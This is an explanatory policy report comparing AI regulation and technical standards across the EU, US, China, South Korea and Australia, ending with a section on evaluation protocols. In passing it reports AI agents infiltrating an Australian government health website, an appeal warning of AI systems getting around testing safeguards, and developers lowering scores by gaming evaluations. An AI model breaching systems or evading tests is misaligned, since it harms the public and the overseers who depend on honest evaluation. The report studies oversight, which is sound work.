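The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its parts take effect at different times. The bans on unacceptable uses have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for models a year later, on 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

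A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by having testers attack it, and must reduce the risks this reveals. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand documents and can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to restrict the model or take it off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and a provider can incur it for refusing to let the Commission evaluate the model.

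The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Providers that sign it can point to its measures when the Commission asks how they meet the Act, while those that don't must show that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still meet all its duties under the Act.

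Signing the code does not protect a company that breaks the Act, although the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Harmonised European standards will have a stronger effect once they exist, because the law will presume that a provider who follows them complies. Until then, a provider can choose not to follow the code, but it must then explain to the Commission by itself how it complies.

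National authorities, rather than the Commission, enforce most of the rules for AI systems. They can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover for a banned use, 15 million or 3% for breaching the duties on high-risk systems, and 7.5 million or 1% for giving them misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued for the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. From 2 December 2026, the same law also bans AI systems that make child sexual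 abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

So a hospital that uses an AI agent to rank emergency patients has sixteen more months before the high-risk duties apply to it, and its patients face the same danger in the meantime. The delay came from the standards, which were the slowest of the documents the statute depends on.

### The United States: federal promises, state laws

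On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, so a company would not be fined for dismissing its auditor.

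Public promises can have legal consequences in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might easily build a case against a company that advertised an outside audit it knew had not taken place. Such a case would punish the company for misleading the public, but it would not require any company to promise an audit.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, which makes their own commitments legally binding. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger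 of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation.

This design takes few resources to enforce and leaves the commitments to developers, who know their models best. It also rewards modest promises. A developer that promises to test every model for two months with outside experts but stops after six weeks has broken the law, while a rival that promises only a week of testing and delivers it has complied. The obligation to publish is meant to limit this problem by letting customers, journalists and legislators compare the two frameworks. But California has no power to reject a weak framework, and this law doesn't allow the state to test a model or block its release.

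After amendments, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have to register from November 2026. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services oversees developers. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed in 2025.

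Federal law on the same subject could displace both state laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so California and New York can enforce theirs unless Congress displaces them or a court strikes them down. Companies that want "one national standard" can have in mind either a federal law that would require more of developers than the states do, or one that would remove the state duties and leave only something like the accord.

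### South Korea and Australia: new statutes

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI. Suppliers of high-impact systems must manage the risks, explain the results as far as they can and keep people in charge of them. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report to the ministry on how they have done so. Large foreign companies with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative.

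The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars. For most duties, the ministry can fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct the fault. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This is a deliberately gentle start for a law meant to promote the AI industry as well as regulate it. The low fine may help explain why so few companies have asked the ministry whether their systems count as high-impact.

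Australia, by contrast, moved toward binding rules after an accident in which OpenAI agents infiltrated a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the government released the recommendations of a review of the incident and announced that it would legislate protections for frontier AI. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

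Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have six duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of those models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

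A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would give it technical advice. The duty to allow independent evaluation goes further than California's SB 53, which requires developers to describe the role of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

For now, all this is a statement of intent. Piper Alderman points out that the government has published no draft bill, start date or definition of a frontier company, and has not said how large the penalties will be. The government also has not settled how evaluators would get access to a model without exposing the developer's commercial secrets. A parliamentary committee whose early advice matches the six duties was due to deliver its full report on 30 November. The wording of the law will decide most of what matters to an evaluator, because "allow independent evaluation"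 could mean a month with the unreleased model and its safeguards switched off, or an afternoon with the public chatbot.

How far to protect companies that report incidents is an open question in every country that makes reporting compulsory, because a report gives the regulator evidence against the company. The Australian committee therefore proposed wider "limited use protections", which restrict how the authorities can use certain voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement against the company that supplied it. The review of the health website incident made a similar recommendation, which the government accepted, but the announcement of the new duties didn't mention these protections. Companies will report as little as they can if the protections are too narrow, but a company could escape a penalty by reporting its own wrongdoing if they are too broad.

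### What a violation costs

For a developer with revenue of two billion dollars a year, the maximum fines look like this.

| Jurisdiction | Enforcer | Maximum fine for a breach of the developer's duties | Share of a year's revenue | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | CAC and other agencies | Depends on which law the company broke | Up to 5% for serious personal data offences | Can hold up a public launch or suspend the service |
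| EU, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or 60 million dollars | Can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| California | Attorney general | 1 million dollars per violation | 0.05% | None under SB 53 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Attorney general | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | 0.05%, then 0.15% | None under the RAISE Act |
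| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | 0.001% | Can order the company to stop or correct a violation |
| Australia (proposed) | New regulator | Not yet set | Unknown | Not yet settled |

Such a developer has revenue of about 5.5 million dollars a day. The largest EU fine would equal eleven days of that revenue, a single Californian fine less than five hours, and the Korean fine about five minutes. If a new model brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, delaying it by a week for more testing would cost nearly four million dollars, so it would be cheaper to release the model on time and pay a single Californian fine.

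That calculation leaves out several pressures on companies. California can count several violations in one case, a lawsuit by the attorney general would frighten customers and investors, and a company's broken safety promise would be useful evidence for anyone who later sued it over an accident. But these pressures are strongest for companies with a reputation to protect, and a rich newcomer with few customers may not care much about them. The power to stop a release works on both kinds of company, and of these jurisdictions only China routinely uses it before a product reaches the public.

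### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty political leaders, researchers and company heads by video, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*. The meeting produced the Paris call for AI safety and security, which builds on a September appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland. That appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), warned of capable AI systems getting around testing safeguards.

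Published copies of the declaration list different signatories. The copy that the Government of the Netherlands posted on 10 November lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day earlier, lists only six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil society signatories, including LawZero, the organisation of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

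Timing is the most likely explanation for the missing governments. According to the Canadian page, the call remains open to new endorsements, and dpa-AFX, citing the French presidency, reported that the leaders of all three countries took part in the meeting while only six governments had signed. It is unclear why Sakana AI is missing from the later list. Both lists include more companies than the seven that Libnanews counted.

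The wording also differs slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy name verification as an urgent need, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian copy lists only the other three. Verification is the most important of the four for anyone hoping that governments will check what companies tell them, though Ottawa may have posted an earlier draft.

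Signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The non-sensitive results they publish are to follow a standard format, and the public repository could also hold test tools. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

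The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer could keep this promise by giving evaluators the same access it gave them last year. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have set none.

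Critics objected to the Paris Call within a day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for technology law at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". He said such statements can't replace regulation, and he faulted Canada's prime minister for seeming to dislike regulators.

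The list of absentees also supports the critics. BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments have not signed the call, and neither have Google and Meta. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, so his government knew what it was declining. South Korea, Australia and the EU as a body have not signed either. None of the authorities writing or enforcing the rules described above has therefore signed, except through three EU members, France, Finland and the Netherlands, where the AI Act applies anyway.

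### Should the frameworks have stayed voluntary?

Speed is the best argument for voluntary frameworks. The Finnish president published the September appeal seven weeks before the Paris call. TC260 published the second version of China's framework a year after the first. By contrast, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first high-risk duties will apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission made its proposal, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models later.

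Ease of revision matters for the same reason. Evaluators still disagree about how to test agents, and a method written into law this year could be useless next year. TC260 could add a heading for agents by publishing a new edition, while California's legislature would have to pass an amendment. Sheehan and Singer attribute a similar view to China's policy community, which hopes that frequently updated standards and evaluations, written with technologists, will make burdensome new regulation unnecessary.

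Voluntary agreements can also give countries information they couldn't obtain through their own laws. Sierra Leone has no realistic way to force OpenAI to hand over test results, because OpenAI could stop serving the country and lose very little. As a party to the Paris call, Sierra Leone can at least read whatever OpenAI and the other signatories put in the repository.

The record of earlier promises is mixed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and a few more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such policies, which is an achievement for a promise with no penalty. These policies also made legislation easier, because SB 53 largely requires large developers to do what several of them were already doing. Without those examples, legislators would have had to guess what a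 workable safety framework looks like.

Several signatories of the Seoul commitments had published no safety framework, and nobody could force them to. Even companies that had published one could be late in reporting results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the dispute went no further. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that published its report weeks after the release would face a fine, and a court could settle the dispute.

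Binding rules have a mixed record too. Under China's rules, hundreds of services have registered and labels are compulsory, but the rules mostly concern content. The EU's Act gives the Commission a legal right to test models, though the Commission had held its enforcement powers for barely three months when leaders signed the Paris call. The Act's rules for hospitals and employers have been delayed by more than a year. South Korea's law has so far brought few requests for a ruling. It is too early to judge the White House Accord, which was six weeks old at the time of the Paris call.

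Rules should be binding where developers have a reason to refuse, and can be voluntary where they don't. Developers have little reason to resist a common format for test results or shared definitions, and experts can improve these faster if no parliament has to approve each change. Developers have more reason to refuse access to an unreleased model or prompt disclosure of an accident, because both can cost them money and embarrass them when outsiders most need the access or information. The Paris call lets developers judge when independent evaluation is appropriate, but Australia's plan would take that decision away from them if the proposed duty remains in the final text.

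## How technical standards turn duties into tests

Even a binding duty can be too vague to check. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness, meaning roughly that they should keep working properly when their inputs or surroundings are unexpected. The Act doesn't specify how large a disturbance a system must withstand or how many mistakes it may make, so two careful inspectors could examine the same hospital software and disagree about whether it complies.

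### From a phrase to a pass mark

A technical standard can settle such disagreements in advance. For the agent that ranks patients in an emergency department, a standard might require the tester to take 1,000 past cases, add typing errors like those a tired nurse makes, rerun the ranking and count the patients whose urgency level changes. It might allow at most ten changes. These figures are invented, but with figures like them an assessor could check "appropriate robustness" in an afternoon. The standard would also have to specify the number of errors per record, because almost any system would pass if each record had only one misplaced comma.

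Once a law or contract refers to a technical standard, an assessor checks the product against each requirement in it. A hospital can write a standard into a purchase contract even if no law mentions it.

The limit of ten patients in a thousand is partly a moral choice. Engineers can measure how often the ranking changes, and doctors can estimate how many patients this would harm, but neither figure shows how much harm is acceptable. Whoever sets the limit decides how much is acceptable for every hospital using the standard.

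### The European route

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the four-step procedure for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request. It first asked for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and issued an amended request in 2025.
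2. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, write the standards. Experts in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, prepare a draft, and the national members comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. Normally a second, formal vote follows.
3. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If the standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.
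4. From then on, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is the presumption of conformity.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. A provider that follows a cited cybersecurity standard doesn't have to argue that its defences are adequate, and an authority that disagrees must show why. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a standard on record-keeping doesn't show that a system is accurate. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

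For nearly all the sensitive uses in Annex III, including emergency triage, the Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider of a biometric system may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, failing those, common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside assessor authorised by a member state.

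### One standard cited, others late

The first standard to complete the route was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. Providers that apply it are presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires them to run a quality management system, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

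The standards closer to actual testing are behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, is meant to give assessors the objective criteria they need to decide whether a technical or organisational measure adequately deals with a vulnerability. It reached the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and its publication is listed for January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*, reached the same stage fifteen months late, and its publication is listed for 30 May 2027. A third draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went to enquiry in May 2026.

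EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard stays on schedule and takes as long, it will give a presumption of conformity from about the end of August 2027. Providers would then have three months to adapt before the high-risk duties start to apply in December.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to save time by skipping the formal vote on a draft that does well in the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. When they skip the vote, they leave the enquiry comments for the next version. An expert who notices during the enquiry that a test is too easy may therefore still see it published, and providers could rely on it until the revision comes out.

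The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk duties only after standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension. If a standard is still missing in December 2027, a provider will have to work out for itself what "appropriate robustness" means and defend its answer to the authorities. Small companies may struggle with this because they can't hire people to do it as easily as large ones can. The Commission can fill a gap with common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as standards, but it would have to write them first.

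I think fixed dates are still the better choice. Many of the experts who draft standards work for companies that would have to comply. Under the original proposal, slow drafting could have given those companies more time, but now it only creates uncertainty for them.

However, the transitional rule also gives companies an incentive to release systems before the duties begin. A high-risk system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A company that sells its triage software to private hospitals in November 2027 could avoid the duties for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

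### Certifying a company and testing a product

EN 18286 is a quality management standard, so it concerns the company more than the product. It provides a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that the standard "changes everything". A provider needs procedures for testing its triage software, but the standard doesn't set a limit on how many wrong rankings are acceptable.

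The best-known international standard of this kind is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for developing or using AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider the effects of its AI on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. Certification bodies send auditors to read the documents, interview staff and look at examples of the work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI.

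A test-method standard describes how to take a measurement. ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, explains how to use mathematical proof to check whether a neural network's output stays stable while its input varies within set limits. NIST's draft AI 800-2 gives guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. A product standard sets the result a product must achieve. Checking a duty such as "appropriate robustness" takes both a method and a required result, and a management-system standard provides neither.

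Suppose a frontier developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It rates the risk of misuse for cyberattacks as low because its own testers got the model to solve only 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The auditor confirms that the company has a procedure for such assessments, followed it and had a responsible manager sign the result, but does not rerun the hacking tasks. If a more skilled team with better tools could have got the model to solve 60%, the audit would not reveal it.

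A management-system certificate remains valid when the developer's model changes. These certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year, and a frontier developer may release several models between audits. The newest model could have abilities that nobody at the company foresaw at the first audit. Two developers can also hold the same certificate even if one makes a modest translation tool and the other makes a model that can break into hospital networks.

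The certificate is still worth having, because a company that keeps no records and puts nobody in charge of risk might run an excellent test and then ignore the result. A government can reasonably ask for an organised developer as well as a safe model, provided that it doesn't treat evidence that the developer is organised as evidence that the model is safe.

European standards will not fill this gap for frontier models soon, because the Commission's request covers the requirements for high-risk systems. The resulting standards will not include a test for whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a nerve agent. The EU relies on the Code of Practice, and on the methods developers choose under it, to assess that risk.

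### China: question banks and pass marks

China has gone further in putting numbers into its standards. Besides national standards, it has association standards, which industry associations write and their members agree to adopt. An association doesn't need a ministry to issue its standard, so it can move quickly and try out requirements that may later enter a national one.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654, is the Standardization Administration of China's national standard for the safety of public generative AI services. It took effect on 1 November 2025, after TC260 published a technical document on the subject in February 2024. The T in its number marks it as recommended, but its stated purposes include supporting the registration of services that could sway public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it.

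An appendix lists 31 risks under five headings: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. A second appendix describes how to test for them.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in the model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
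| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items of each type by hand, and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable by hand, and 98% by software |

The third test stops a company from passing the second with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Companies must update the question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model on a fixed list.

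These figures make GB/T 45654 far easier to check than a duty to be "appropriately" safe, but a dangerous model could still pass because the 90% mark applies to all the risks together. If the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern the promotion of terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25, pass all the others and score 97.5%. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would prevent this, though the assessor would need larger samples to apply it fairly.

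Sampling error matters less than this. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time should fail, but it has about a one in six chance of reaching the required 90% on a single sample of 1,000 answers. It must pass both human and software grading, which lowers its chance of passing to about 3% if the two samples are separate and the graders are equally strict.

A bigger weakness is that the standard sets the size and coverage of the question bank but doesn't supply the questions. A company can write easy questions, and its score will look the same as a rival's score on harder ones. The test methods are also only "for reference", although the 90% requirement is in the main text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in a note to its English translation that it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

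The list of risks also has little on dangerous capabilities. It covers content that incites violence or endangers national security, but it has no entry for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks carried out by agents, or loss of control. A service that passes every test in GB/T 45654 usually avoids forbidden content, but a foreign government worried about hacking would learn almost nothing about that risk from the results.

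In July 2026 Chinese officials began work on an AI safety benchmark, which is closer to a common test. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported that a research centre led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark will assess models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The method combines human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which software feeds a model many odd or malformed inputs to find ones that make it fail.

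The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654, and the same research centre helped draft that standard. The officials therefore probably intend to turn the standard's list into a shared set of tests. This would keep companies from writing easy questions for themselves. But companies that help build the benchmark may see its questions early, so the centre would have to keep some questions secret or replace them often.

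### What a crosswalk can save

A company that sells in several countries may have to answer similar questions under several frameworks. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority completed a crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework with its own software. AI Verify combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability.

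Each row of a crosswalk pairs requirements on the same subject. A row on fairness might match AI Verify's bias checks with the item in NIST's framework on evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. A bank that has tested its lending software for Singapore can see that it already has much of the evidence an American customer following NIST would want. It can reuse the test report, the data description and the record of who approved the system, and spend its time on the requirements with no match.

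Using the same report for both frameworks saves paperwork, and a small company can save a lot of it. This works well here because neither framework sets a general pass mark. Under both, the bank measures bias and decides for itself how much is acceptable.

A match in the table does not mean that two tests are equivalent. "Robustness" in one framework may mean coping with typing errors, while the nearest entry in the other concerns deliberate attacks. A system can do well on the first and badly on the second. A match can also hold in only one direction, since meeting a broad requirement may satisfy a narrower one but not vice versa.

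Different pass marks are a harder problem. Suppose a Chinese assessor asks a chatbot 300 questions it should refuse, and it refuses every one. This is far better than the 95% that GB/T 45654 expects. A second country wants evidence that the chatbot answers fewer than one such question in a thousand. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent questions is

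(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 questions, a perfect score shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The second country needs around 3,000 questions without a failure, but the Chinese assessor asked only 300. A crosswalk cannot replace the 2,700 questions that were not asked. Whether the authorities may legally accept each other's certificates is a separate matter.

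### Companies on the drafting committees

Standards bodies need people who know how AI systems fail, and many of those people work for the companies that sell the systems. Someone who has spent a year defending a chatbot against attacks will spot a useless test sooner than most officials. Companies can also say whether a small provider could afford a test, or whether the test would require data that nobody has.

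GB/T 45654 lists 41 drafting organisations, and more than half are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Several of these companies offer services that the standard covers, so they benefit from easy tests and low pass marks. There is no evidence that they chose the 90% pass mark because their own models could reach it, but the clause that sets it does not explain the figure. Universities and state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, also took part and may have wanted a higher mark.

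Europe discloses less about who drafts its AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release the minutes of meetings. When the group asked for the affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents showing them. That answer is odd because the Commission must check whether CEN and CENELEC involve small companies and civil society, and it had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21 in early 2026.

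Harmonised standards have legal effects, which strengthens the case for openness. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over building materials, that such standards form part of EU law. Citizens can read the AI Act for free and find out which members of parliament voted for it, and they should also be able to find out who wrote the detailed requirements in the standards.

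In its defence, the Commission says it reviews every standard before citing it and can refuse a bad one. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. This is a real safeguard, but the Commission concedes that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard fulfils the law's aims. Rejecting a late standard would also leave providers without guidance just before the duties begin, so the Commission will be under pressure to accept an imperfect one.

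Companies share the committees with other organisations. The European consumer organisation ANEC took part in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But a consumer group with a few experts can't attend as many meetings as a company that pays several people to work on standards almost full-time.

The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed transparency in the development of EU AI standards on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing the drafters' affiliations would help outsiders spot a conflict of interest, but not tell whether a pass mark is too low. For that, the drafters would have to publish their reasons for each figure and the scores that existing systems achieved in trials. Companies are well placed to advise on how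 to put realistic typing errors into a patient's record, but a public authority should set the number of patients a hospital may rank wrongly, since companies have no special claim to decide it.

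## What an evaluation protocol specifies

A pass mark means little until evaluators have settled how to measure the result. Suppose a government lets a developer release a model only if the model solves fewer than 12% of a set of hacking problems. The developer could lower the score by wording the problems badly, giving the model little time to think, or leaving on the filters that make it refuse. An evaluation protocol specifies these choices in advance, or at least requires the evaluator to record them.

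In February 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a first list of agreed practices and open questions. In July, the Network completed a best-practice guide for third-party evaluators, which builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute takes part in the Network to promote practices that, among other things, "reflect American values". Little in the guide is specifically American, since its advice on sample sizes and software versions would suit any country.

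It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. The software may be a simple program that compares each answer with a key, or another language model that judges longer answers.

### From a purpose to a set of problems

The evaluator begins by writing down the reason for the test. An authority that wants to rank five models needs problems on which their scores will differ, while one worried about criminal use needs problems like those criminals have to solve. The reason also determines which mistakes matter. In the Network's example, a company testing hiring software may care most about not missing strong candidates, or about keeping out weak ones. The same software could pass a test designed for one of these goals and fail a test designed for the other.

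Next the evaluator defines the construct, which is the ability under test. "Hacking" is too broad, because it includes finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it and staying hidden in a network. The Network advises evaluators to define the construct precisely, state what it leaves out and measure its parts separately. For the government in the example, the construct could be the ability to find a security flaw in a short piece of unfamiliar code, in which case a low score would not be evidence about the ability to stay hidden.

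DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, illustrates why the parts need separate scores. Scale AI developed it with the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dangerous. A single score for chemistry knowledge and willingness to share it would not distinguish a model that doesn't know the answers from one that knows them but refuses to give them.

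Most evaluators will first look for an existing benchmark. Software packages such as Inspect, from the UK institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, include many benchmarks. The Network tells evaluators to read the items by hand where they can, find out how others have used them and check that the difficulty is right. If all the leading models score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. Scores from people who attempt the same problems also help, because a score of 10% is poor if students find the problems easy but remarkable if professionals can't solve them. Evaluators should also consider whether the questions appeared in the models' training data.

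The Network warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards tasks that a machine can score. A program can easily check whether a model has named the faulty line of code, but not whether an email would trick a bank clerk into giving away a password, even though a criminal may find the email more useful. The Network advises evaluators to give a reason for using automatic grading and to compare the machine's grades with human ones on a sample of answers.

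### Same grading, different prompts

The evaluator can now design the protocol, choosing which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to run the model and how to score its output. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* lists the aims in NIST's draft as comparability, external validity, cost control and protection against cheating. The Network adopts the first three as its design principles and treats cheating as a fault to look for in the results.

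For external validity, the test should resemble real use as closely as is practical. If customers will hold long conversations with a chatbot, one-line exam questions are a poor test of it. Controlling costs mostly means deciding how many test items and repetitions the evaluator can afford.

Comparability is harder, and the Network usefully distinguishes between grading outputs and generating them. Grading should always be the same for every model, because if one model's answers go to a strict judge and another's to a lenient one, the difference in scores could reflect the judges rather than the models. Prompts and settings may have to differ between models, because a prompt that works badly on a model shows little about what that model could do.

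Suppose model A solves 10% of the hacking problems and model B solves 4% when both receive the same prompt. With a different prompt layout, model B solves 13%, while no other prompt raises model A's score above 10%. A company that must use one fixed prompt with whichever model it buys should use the 10% and 4% figures. A government worried about crime should use 10% and 13%, since criminals will look for the prompt that works. Under the 12% rule, model B passes when tested with the shared prompt but fails when tested with the layout it needs.

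This freedom can make comparisons unfair. An evaluator could spend a month finding good prompts for one model and an afternoon on another, perhaps only because the first has better documentation. The Network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. A reader of that record could spot the unequal effort but couldn't correct the scores for it. Two institutes that share a protocol could avoid the problem by agreeing to spend equal effort on each model, for example the same number of working days and the same computing budget.

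Using the same grading method doesn't guarantee accurate grades. If a language model used as a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, a model that solves 10% of the problems will be credited with 9% of the total for correct answers and another 4.5% for wrong ones. Its reported score of 13.5% is above the pass mark, and adding more problems won't bring it down. The Network suggests using several judges or several grading guides and measuring how well they agree. Agreement helps only if the judges don't share the same weakness, so the sample graded by people remains the more important check.

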